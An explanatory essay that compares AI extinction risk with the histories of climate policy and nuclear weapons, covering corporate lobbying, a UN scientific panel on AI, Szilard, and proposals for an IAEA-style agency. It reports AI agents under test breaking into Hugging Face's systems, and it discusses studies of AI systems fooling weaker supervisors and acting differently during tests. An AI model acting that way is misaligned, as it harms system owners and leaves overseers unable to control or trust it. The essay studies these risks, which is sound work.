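The second premise is only partly true. AI does have powerful companies behind it. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, is the world's most valuable company, worth over $5 trillion, according to a 2026 essay in the magazine Resources. Whether the harm is delayed depends on how fast AI improves. And if extinction came within politicians' own lifetimes, they couldn't leave the harm to foreigners or later generations.

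AI companies deciding whether to slow down face the same collective action problem that countries face over emissions. A company that slows down alone loses business to its rivals, while everyone shares any safety that results. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a longtime climate campaigner, contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI laboratories and perhaps two dozen states that matter. Having far fewer parties should make agreement easier to reach.

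A treaty on superintelligent AI may not be easier to keep than a climate treaty. A country that ignores a climate treaty adds warming in proportion to its own emissions, so a treaty that covers 90 per cent of emissions achieves most of what a universal one would. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a treaty that covered nine out of ten AI laboratories might do little more than delay the disaster.

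### Companies that hide a danger and companies that advertise one

In its summary of the chapter by Baum and colleagues, GCRI says corporate AI development could follow the same path as the fossil fuel industry, which has tried to play down global warming.

From the late 1970s, scientists at the oil company Exxon told its managers that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, and their forecasts were about right. In 1989 oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against binding cuts and emphasised how much scientists did not know. A plan drafted for the American Petroleum Institute in 1998 defined victory partly as getting average citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science. The companies only had to persuade people that it was too early to act, not prove that warming was harmless.

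AI companies seem to do the opposite, since the heads of several have said publicly that their technology could cause human extinction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks this serves the same purpose. He traces the older tactic to a December 1953 meeting of American tobacco executives, who decided to respond to evidence about smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies direct attention to speculative future disasters so that present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and so that only the companies seem able to manage what they have made.

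Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them followed it. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction, and she later pushed to weaken much of the Act. He also writes that official documents from before 2023, such as American ones from 2016, never listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI.

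This last claim is doubtful. A White House report of October 2016 described a scenario in which superintelligent machines escape human control and humanity goes extinct, though it concluded that such worries should have little influence on current policy. The failure of the moratorium also has an innocent explanation, since someone who wants everybody to stop may still refuse to stop alone. The fear is much older than the companies, so their interests can't explain its origin, though they may help explain why it spread so quickly in 2023.

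A better test of the companies' sincerity is how they respond to laws aimed at the disasters they describe. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass casualties and similar harm. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, opposed the bill and said such rules should come from the federal government. After the bill was amended, Anthropic decided that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill. According to Resources, AI companies have asked for federal action for years. A company would lobby for it in much the same way whether it believed in the danger or saw that a single federal rule could displace stricter state ones.

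Technology companies also still use the older tactic of casting doubt on evidence of harm. Kayser-Bril reports that experts for Meta and YouTube argued at a trial in March 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares the industry's funding of academic research with the oil companies' efforts to shape science and film, a kind of influence that doesn't require denial. So a company that talks freely about harms nobody can sue it for yet may still cast doubt on those that could bring lawsuits now.

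But even self-interested candour makes some difference. Exxon's managers could keep their scientists' forecasts to themselves for years, whereas the head of an AI company who has publicly warned of extinction can't later claim that nobody knew. Public warnings remove one cause of the climate delay, ignorance of the danger, but they don't reduce the cost of acting.

### MIRI's reasons for rejecting the comparison

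In 2013, MIRI applied its six criteria to climate change and concluded that the case probably gives limited insight into how policy-makers will handle AI. The harm from warming falls mainly on poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers have much less personal incentive to prevent it. MIRI also thought the expected damage from climate change was far smaller than that from AI.

The point about who suffers still largely holds. Heat killed about 60,000 people in Europe in the summer of 2022, but few of them were in government. However, the point applies to only some of the dangers from AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts created by the UN General Assembly, finds that many of AI's existing harms fall disproportionately on disadvantaged people. The climate record may be a good guide to how much neglect to expect for those harms, but it is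 a worse guide to how politicians would treat a danger they believed threatened their own lives.

The point about expected damage depends on a probability of extinction that a sceptic about AI would dispute. The World Health Organization expects climate change to cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from hunger, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. If that rate lasted for 75 years, the total would be about 19 million. A 5 per cent chance of AI killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, but a sceptic who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent gets only 8 million. Expected deaths from the two dangers are equal at a probability of about 0.23 per cent. MIRI's ranking therefore holds even for someone fairly sceptical about AI, but it can't be used to persuade someone who thinks extinction by AI is practically impossible.

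MIRI wanted to predict what policy-makers will do, and policy-makers act on the damage they expect, not the damage MIRI expects. If most of them think that AI will probably be fine and that any disaster is far off, they are in much the same position as politicians who heard about global warming in 1990. The comparison with climate change would then hold for the period in which preparation would be most useful.

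MIRI's climate figures also need updating. MIRI put the median loss for the world's poorest people at about 20 per cent of income a year, and quoted an estimate that warming would cause only 13 per cent of deaths from hunger, malaria and extreme weather up to 2085. It found few qualified scientists who expected even an unusually large temperature rise by 2100 to do more than begin to make some regions uninhabitable.

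Some of the news since then is good. In 2013 many projections without new policies put warming this century at around 4°C, but in 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C. *Notes from the other existential risk* gives much of the credit to China, which makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. The likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide stayed close to Charney's 1.5 to 4.5°C for decades, but the IPCC has narrowed it to between 2.5 and 4°C.

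The severe end of the range looks worse than MIRI suggested. 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. Luke Kemp's chapter *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* warns that even 1.5°C of lasting warming would probably set off several tipping elements, parts of the climate system that keep changing once they pass a threshold. These include tropical coral reefs, which would die, and the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, which would slowly collapse. *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?* looks two or three centuries ahead, whereas MIRI stopped at 2100, and argues that warming could threaten civilisation if the climate proves highly sensitive and governments keep reversing their policies. The United States has already left the Paris Agreement twice. A runaway greenhouse effect like that on Venus, the only warming scenario on Bostrom's 2002 list,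 still seems practically impossible.

MIRI conceded that any useful parallel would lie in the tail risk, which economists have studied closely in the climate case. Resources cites a 2014 paper by Martin Weitzman on "fat tails", meaning distributions in which extreme outcomes remain fairly probable. If, for example, there is a 99 per cent chance that warming costs 2 per cent of the world's income and a 1 per cent chance that it costs all of it, the average loss is just under 3 per cent, and about a third of that comes from the 1 per cent chance. Weitzman concluded that even an unlikely catastrophe can justify strong policies. Resources calls AI "climate change on steroids" and applies his reasoning to it.

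Governments have not acted as if they agreed with him. The emission paths usually described as consistent with the 2°C limit give roughly a two-in-three chance of staying below it, which leaves a far greater risk than people accept when they board an aircraft. This is probably the part of the climate record most relevant to concerns about superintelligence, because even after decades of advice, governments planned for a likely outcome and accepted a large chance of a worse one.

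### Thermometers and substitutes

People also understand climate change better than they understand AI. Instruments can directly measure the gases that cause warming, and scientists have decades of data on the effects. Chatonsky (2026) calls this the "legibility" of the climate in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* Nobody has a comparable instrument for the risk from AI. Researchers can test what a system can do, but a good score doesn't show what the system would do with more power.

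Governments can't measure the danger from AI as they can measure carbon dioxide, but this difference is no reason to expect a quicker response to AI. They had excellent measurements of carbon dioxide for most of the period in which they failed to reduce it, and a danger they can't measure gives them even more opportunity to delay. Progress on AI safety is also hard to see, because the usual sign of success is the absence of a disaster rather than something visible like a new wind farm.

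Having a remedy distinguishes climate change from AI risk less clearly than people often suppose. In the 1970s the obvious way to stop warming was to use much less energy, which hardly anyone would accept. The obvious way to avoid a dangerous superintelligence is not to build one, which is just as easy to understand and about as unpopular with the people who would have to hold back. Climate policy now has a substitute that provides most of the same benefits, but AI policy doesn't. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI, as solar power now often is compared with coal.

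That view is perhaps too pessimistic about ordinary faults, because businesses will pay extra for software that doesn't delete their files. It is more plausible for faults that stay hidden until the system is powerful, because customers won't pay to remove faults they can't see.

| | Climate change | Superintelligent AI | Likely effect on the response to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Decades of direct measurements | Tests of ability, but no agreed measure of risk | Slower |
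| Remedy | Cheap substitutes for many uses of fossil fuels | No proven way to build it safely | Slower |
| Who must act | Billions of emitters | A few companies and perhaps two dozen states | Faster |
| Effect of one holdout | Adds its own share of warming | Could cause the whole disaster | Slower |
| Money needed | Trillions of dollars to rebuild energy systems | Little for safety measures, but perhaps large benefits forgone | Unclear |
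| Producers' public position | Mostly denial for decades | Several leading companies admit the danger | Probably faster |

*Notes from the other existential risk* argues that the benefits of AI are the greatest obstacle to restraint, because nobody ever claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. This understates the benefits of fossil fuels, which heated homes, powered hospitals and made the fertiliser that feeds billions of people. Anyone proposing to restrict them in 1979 was asking for an enormous sacrifice.

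### How much time there is

A response that takes 25 years might be adequate for a danger 50 years away and useless for one that arrives in five. Most people who compare AI with climate change say that AI is developing faster than the climate is changing. The UN panel's preliminary report offers some support for this, citing a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months.

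If that continued for three years, a system that can now do a day's work on its own could do about seven weeks' work at the slower rate, or about two years' work at the faster one. By contrast, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rises by well under 1 per cent a year.

However, the trend concerns software, where a machine can check its own work by running it. The same panel finds that AI remains weak in reliability, in dealing with the physical world and in long projects with many steps. Nobody knows how long a task a system would have to manage before it became dangerous, so the exponential curve shows rapid change but not when AI will reach that point.

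Some insiders expect disaster very soon. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, said in early September 2026 that the people who build AI think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Insiders like him may see systems before the public does, and they sometimes give up a good deal of money to speak. But knowing current systems helps only so much in predicting what far more capable ones will do, and nobody has a record of correct predictions about extinction.

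Slower forecasts also come from people who know the field. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Asked when machines could do every job, they gave even odds by 2116, 69 years later, though the two questions describe nearly the same event. The forecast for tasks had also moved 13 years closer since a survey a year earlier, which put it at 2060. The researchers answered before the systems of 2024 to 2026 existed, so the slow forecasts deserve no more confidence than the fast ones. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that existential risk is not the pressing problem that alarmists think, but that laboratories will have to deal with it if they want to build generally intelligent machines.

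If the 2023 statement on extinction corresponds to the first IPCC report, and governments then take as long as they took to reach the Paris Agreement, they would sign a comparable agreement on AI, also without penalties, in 2048. That is about when the machines would arrive on the researchers' forecast for tasks, and nearly two decades after they would arrive on Coxon's.

Climate change can also be fast in some respects. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* compares a prediction market's forecasts of AGI with dates for tipping points, including a very speculative range of 2037 to 2055 for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Either AGI or the tipping points could come first. Predictability is a more important difference than speed. People can forecast the rate at which carbon dioxide accumulates fairly well, but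 nobody has forecast the abilities of AI systems nearly as well.

### An IPCC for AI

In October 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as the climate crisis, according to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, a repost of a *Guardian* article. He suggested that oversight could start with a body similar to the IPCC. The next month, governments at a summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to commission a scientific report on advanced AI from an international group of experts. Bengio, who chaired the project, writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the IPCC inspired it.

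The IPCC assesses climate research but does none of its own and makes no rules. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), governments help to choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries for policy-makers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. A government that has approved a summary finds it harder to dismiss the findings later. But each round of assessment takes six or seven years, and governments that dislike the conclusions have made approval increasingly difficult.

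A six-year reporting cycle would be far too slow for AI if the trend in software tasks continued. Even at the slower rate, the length of task a system could handle would grow more than a thousandfold between reports.

The UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with a different design. Its members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They report every year and can publish shorter briefs in between, which receive less scientific scrutiny. Developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative influence over the panel, but richer countries refused, so governments cannot approve or block what it publishes. Governments agreed more easily that technology companies should have no undue influence, though four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

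The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and described an "evidence dilemma", in which policy-makers need evidence to act but may get it too late to use. In 1979, the Charney report had given the same warning about waiting. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, called the new report "the moment the world stops being able to say it didn't know". She said that the members had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, as The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reported.

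The panel's first brief followed on 21 September, about two months after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The IPCC's procedures would not have allowed it to publish a brief that quickly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's conclusion that stopping those agents does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable ones. According to the panel's page for its *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

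The panel has so far avoided the IPCC's slowness, but like the IPCC, it can't make anyone act on the dangers it describes. After the IPCC's first report in 1990, governments could no longer claim ignorance about warming, yet emissions rose for most of the next 35 years. If governments responded late because of who would have to pay, better reports would not solve that problem. The IPCC may still have helped, since the convention followed its first report so quickly, and nobody can know what governments would have done without the IPCC.

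Consensus is also harder to reach. Ressa's requirement keeps weak claims out of the panel's reports, but it can also keep out unlikely disasters, which experts find hardest to agree about. At the launch of the brief, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolation. Joëlle Barral, a panel member who works at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The long delay in acting on climate change came after scientists had agreed. Scientists do not yet agree about superintelligence, so governments that wait for consensus may delay action twice, first until scientists agree and then again afterward.

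Some governments want more than reports. On the day of the brief, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, noted their call to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, neither of which the IPCC can do.

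### Advice from the climate movement

Chatonsky, an Australian investor in AI companies, complained in June 2026 that the world has an extraordinary response to climate change and barely any to the loss of control over AI. He asked for an independent scientific body under the UN, modelled on the IPCC but reporting perhaps every six months. The UN had created a similar body ten months earlier. His proposal includes useful features that the existing panel lacks, such as shared facilities for testing AI systems and protection for researchers who report problems. But it is hard to argue that the people who govern AI ignore the climate precedent when they design institutions, because they have been copying climate institutions since 2023.

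It has more force when applied to tactics. *Notes from the other existential risk* lists five mistakes that climate campaigners made and that people who work on AI safety may be repeating:

1. They turned 1.5°C into a cliff edge, although the science described many thresholds at different temperatures.
2. They treated adaptation, which means preparing for the harm that will happen anyway, as surrender.
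3. They wrote off China as an obstacle.
4. They relied on facts and fear to persuade people.
5. They expected a big enough crisis to force governments to act.

The advice about cliffs fits most dangers from AI, such as fraud or lost jobs, which get worse by degrees. It fits superintelligence badly, because there may be a level of ability beyond which people can't regain control, and nobody knows where that level would be. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* makes the same exception. Adaptation has a similar limit, because a society can prepare for a flood of AI-written propaganda or new kinds of cyberattack but can't adapt to its own extinction.

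China's change of course on climate is an encouraging precedent, but it depended on a substitute for fossil fuels. China could cut the world's emissions and make money by selling solar panels. It will have a similar reason to lead on AI safety only if safety becomes something customers buy. The weaker lesson that does apply to AI is that a country's position ten years ago, or its suspicion of a treaty, is a poor guide to what it will do once its interests change.

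Some evidence supports the advice on persuasion. The essay cites a survey by Anthropic in which 64 per cent of people worried about job losses and only 27 per cent about AI that escapes control, the lowest figure for any concern on the list. Campaigners who talk about jobs or children may well win more support, but it would be for policies about jobs and children, and it isn't obvious that these would help control a superintelligence.

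The climate record gives little reason to expect that a crisis will bring enough change. The essay cites Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the Pakistani floods of 2022, neither of which led to changes on the scale of the problem. Following the writer Roman Krznaric, it argues that rapid change needs a crisis, a popular movement and ready-to-use ideas at the same time. It predicts that the attack on Hugging Face will fade from the news because there is no such movement. That was a reasonable prediction in the summer of 2026, but after two months it is too soon to judge it. Disasters in other fields have sometimes changed policy quickly. Climate is a hard case because nobody can prove from a storm alone that emissions caused it, whereas investigators of an AI accident may be able to show in detail which system did what.

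*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* draws the more useful lesson from the record as a whole, which is that technical progress makes political progress possible. Governments could require clean power once engineers had made it cheap. The paper gives a small example for AI, where legislatures could require AI-generated images to be marked if there were a reliable way to mark them. For superintelligence, the equivalent would be an effective and inexpensive method of control, which researchers can look for whether or not governments are ready to act. But that is probably harder than improving solar panels, because engineers knew what a good panel had to do and could measure its performance.

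### Inheriting the politics

People who want broad support for AI safety have a practical reason to avoid comparing it to climate change, which divides the parties in the United States more sharply than almost any other issue. The Pew Research Center found in 2022 that 78 per cent of Democrats considered climate change a major threat, against 23 per cent of Republicans. If voters see AI safety as another version of the same cause, Republicans may reject it before hearing the argument.

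So far, public worry about AI has not divided along party lines. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* (2026), reports that 50 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2025, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Pew found almost no difference between the parties on that question. Dahlgren still thinks AI safety is becoming a political issue, and cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

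Climate change was not always partisan either. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised action on the greenhouse effect when he ran for president in 1988, and in 1997 senators of both parties voted 95 to 0 against any treaty like the one negotiated in Kyoto later that year. The parties diverged as the proposed remedies became more expensive and as politicians and lobbyists took sides. AI regulation could also become partisan, whether or not people compare AI to climate change. Hou and colleagues found that small changes of wording had little immediate effect on opinion, so a single comparison to climate change is unlikely to do much harm.

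The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI did not mention climate change, and whatever the reason for the omission, it probably made the statement easier for conservatives to sign. Comparing AI to climate change can also mislead people who already support climate policy. They may assume that AI needs the same measures and has the same opponents, but the number of companies involved and the lack of a safe substitute suggest that both are different.

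## Nuclear weapons as a precedent

People who want governments to take AI seriously often compare it to nuclear weapons, perhaps partly because voters disagree about climate policy but hardly any want a nuclear war. They draw at least four comparisons: to the scientists who foresaw the bomb and tried to keep it secret, to the physicists who checked beforehand whether it would ignite the atmosphere, to governments' attempt to control the technology jointly, and to their reliance on fear of retaliation after that attempt failed. These episodes turned out as they did for different reasons, so each comparison needs to be assessed separately.

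### Szilard's warnings

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to London, read the remark in a newspaper. By his own account, he was crossing a street when he thought of a way to get that power. An element could sustain a chain reaction if each of its atoms released two neutrons when split by one, and that reaction might run a power station or destroy a city. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Szilard had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* the year before. The novel describes a war fought with atomic bombs, so Szilard understood what his idea could lead to.

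Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and later gave it to the British navy to keep it secret. Some writers cite him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years in advance and made it less dangerous. Katja Grace, who later surveyed AI researchers about extinction, investigated this claim. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she found that several of his important predictions were right, including that a nuclear bomb would be thousands of times more powerful than existing bombs. She could not tell whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, and it did neither.

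After the discovery of fission in December 1938, the chain reaction was much easier to think of. Szilard wanted to ask the physicists most likely to see it to keep quiet, but he caught a bad cold. Within about a week, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each worked it out. In New York in March 1939, Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi on whether to publish, and he agreed not to. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to hold back. In April it published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a reaction, and a week later German officials met secretly and started a nuclear project. Grace concluded that the French paper led several powers to begin work on a bomb.

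A voluntary agreement to keep a secret fails if any party leaves it. If ten teams make the same discovery and each has a 10 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one will is about 65 per cent. Bostrom and others call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic team in effect decides for everyone.

Szilard had more success keeping later findings secret. He persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor, and persuaded another physicist to delay a paper on what turned out to be plutonium. The Germans measured graphite wrongly and relied on heavy water, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged their only source of it. Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in a prominent journal, but the Germans apparently never noticed. Grace judged that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that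 this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

### Spies and false races

Secrecy worked badly against the Soviet Union. In 1940 Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known scientists had stopped publishing in journals. Soviet spies later collected perhaps 10,000 typed pages on the American and British work, which probably saved the Soviet bomb program one or two years.

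Ord applies this to the suggestion that developers make AI more powerful first and work on control just before it reaches general intelligence. He argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, key ideas would reach rivals within two months to two years. The leading team would then have almost no time to work on safety. Ord concedes that the Soviets had an unusual advantage, since many of their spies were idealists who gave away secrets without pay. A company today has to worry about other motives, such as money, but it also competes in peacetime, when people change jobs freely.

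Theft could matter more for AI than it did for the bomb. By October 1945 the Soviets had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but they still needed almost four years to find uranium, build reactors and test a bomb of their own. Someone who steals a finished AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, needs only enough suitable chips to run the model.

Fermi and Szilard drew opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty about whether a chain reaction was possible. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would work and take precautions. Ord heard the same disagreement at a 2015 conference on AI. Researchers who built AI thought it was conservative to assume that progress would not be faster than expected, while safety specialists thought it was conservative to assume that it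 would be.

In 1939 Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt set up a committee, but the American programme spent only about $15 million over the next three years. In 1941 Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, flew from Britain and found that the committee's head had filed away a British report on the bomb without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant's complaints helped start a programme that spent over a hundred times as much in the following three years. Grace found no sign that Roosevelt's committee had caused that acceleration.

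The scientists feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Their fear was reasonable given what they knew, but the German government had decided against an all-out effort in 1942. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that there would be no German bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

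Researchers who warn a government about a powerful technology may persuade it to build that technology, and the project can outlast the threat that justified it. This is a more worrying precedent for AI than the failure of secrecy. The comparison is loose, because the warning came during a world war and concerned a weapon, whereas companies build AI mainly to sell it. But companies and governments also cite a rival's progress as a reason not to slow down, often with no better information about that rival than the Allies had about Germany.

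### Calculating whether the air would burn

In the summer of 1942 Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever occurred on Earth, and wondered whether it could ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than run such a risk.

Air is mostly nitrogen, and at high enough temperatures nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. The reaction would spread only if each newly heated region gained energy faster than it lost it. Most of the loss comes from fast electrons, which give off radiation that escapes because cool air is transparent to it.

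The physicists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed that nearly every high-energy collision would cause a reaction. A 1946 report found that, even under this assumption, energy losses would exceed gains at any temperature (Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the report's summary). The margin was smallest above 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times the gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would have required the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, whereas the first bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

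The report still called for further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 two American physicists calculated that a bomb could ignite the oceans only if the water had twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it does, and the bomb were about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

Ord doubts that the wartime scientists managed the risk well. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the scientists had a strong motive to find the bomb safe. He points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which Los Alamos physicists assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert. It reacted, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. Ord argues that scientists could also have made a mistake in 1942.

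The comparison is a little unfair to the wartime calculation, because Castle Bravo's designers were trying to predict the size of an explosion, while the earlier physicists had deliberately exaggerated the danger. But exaggerating an estimate protects only against wrong numbers, and the 1954 prediction was wrong because of a process nobody had thought of. The 1946 report also left open the distant possibility of some less simple kind of burning.

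### Tegmark's 90 per cent

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for AI safety, called on AI companies to make a similar calculation before releasing a superintelligence. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that he had calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. According to PC Gamer, he and three of his students had published a paper recommending the approach. They named the probability of losing control the "Compton constant".

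The paper models a plan in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one, which then supervises one stronger still. Tegmark's team had language models play four games that imitate such supervision, and rated the players as in chess. With a gap of 400 points, at which the better chess player would score about 91 per cent, the team estimated that supervision would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in a debating game and 9 to 14 per cent of the time in the others.

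These results are a good reason not to rely on that plan alone. They are much weaker evidence about the fate of the world, because other methods of control might work better and a system that fools its supervisor in a game might be unable to do much harm outside it. The results could also be too optimistic, since the games leave out most of what a superintelligence could try.

The wartime physicists could get a firm answer from poor data about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, because every important unknown had a worst possible value. Nuclei cannot react more often than they meet, and the energy each reaction releases follows from the masses of the nuclei. Even with the unknowns set near their worst values, the calculations showed the reaction dying out. Nobody knows the corresponding limits for AI, such as how much ability a system needs to escape control or how often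 training produces dangerous goals. An analyst can therefore reach any conclusion from no danger to certain disaster, depending on the values assumed. A machine that can recognise a test may also behave differently during one, whereas nitrogen does not.

AI companies could still copy some of the wartime procedure. Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had checked the physics, thought the disaster was impossible, but Compton did at least name a threshold. The median AI researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, 5 per cent, is about 17,000 times that threshold. This estimate is a guess about all future AI, not the calculated risk of one test, so it doesn't show that any particular system is unacceptable. But a company could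 say before a test what risk it would accept, and pay independent experts to argue against going ahead, as Ord thinks the Americans should have done.

### The Baruch Plan

Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States offered to give up its monopoly on the bomb. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which Oppenheimer helped to write, explained why inspection alone would fail. The same plants can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. The report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and do all dangerous nuclear work itself. Any national plant would then be a violation, whatever its purpose, and its discovery would give other countries time to respond.

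Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. His version added punishments that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the bombs first. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted in December, which in practice ended the plan. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

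Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this period for lessons about other powerful technologies. According to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), they found that radical schemes can get broad support when a technology threatens human existence, but that the support "can be tenuous and cynical". Hatz reports that they blame the failure on the growing Cold War, fears about sovereignty, domestic politics and excessive secrecy. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study is also in her review, conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and infer that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead.

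That warning seems sensible, but the Baruch Plan's failure is weak evidence that a fairer offer would work. Stalin had greatly expanded his bomb programme immediately after Hiroshima and already had many of the American designs. He might have rejected any plan that let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union, and one failed negotiation isn't enough to tell which of its faults made it fail.

The plan shows that governments will briefly consider giving up a great deal of power after a shock. AI has had no shock comparable to Hiroshima. If one comes, officials will probably use whatever proposals are ready, and the Acheson–Lilienthal report had to be written in only a few weeks.

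### The treaty and the inspectors

After the Baruch Plan failed, a more modest system succeeded. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they got access to civilian technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament.

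In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it now. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is partly responsible, though the cost of a bomb and American promises to defend allies also discouraged countries from building one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out inspections under the treaty, has had clear failures. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme while they were visiting the sites it had declared. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb three years later. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it can't punish anyone, and any of the council's five permanent members can veto action.

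The heads of OpenAI proposed a similar agency for superintelligence in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) gives a more detailed design based on compute, the processing power used to build and run AI. Governments would require risk assessments, advance approval, and reports on how companies use their data centres. An international agency would monitor these national systems. Countries without approved rules could not import advanced chips, which would give them a reason to join, much as access to civilian nuclear technology did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

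Whether this would work depends mostly on what the inspectors could find. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so its inspectors know how much missing material should alarm them. RAND compared nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as models for governing AI, and found that physical and non-physical assets pose different problems. Software is easy to hide and copy, so proposals for AI concentrate on chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make.

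| | Material for nuclear weapons | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small number of states | A few companies, with one Taiwanese firm making most of the best chips |
| Signs of a secret site | Radiation and chemical traces | No radiation, but heavy use of electricity |
| Amount that should cause alarm | About 8 kg of plutonium | No agreed amount |
| Legitimate uses | Power, medicine and research | Almost any kind of computing |
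| What a cheat gains | A limited number of bombs | A model that costs almost nothing to copy |

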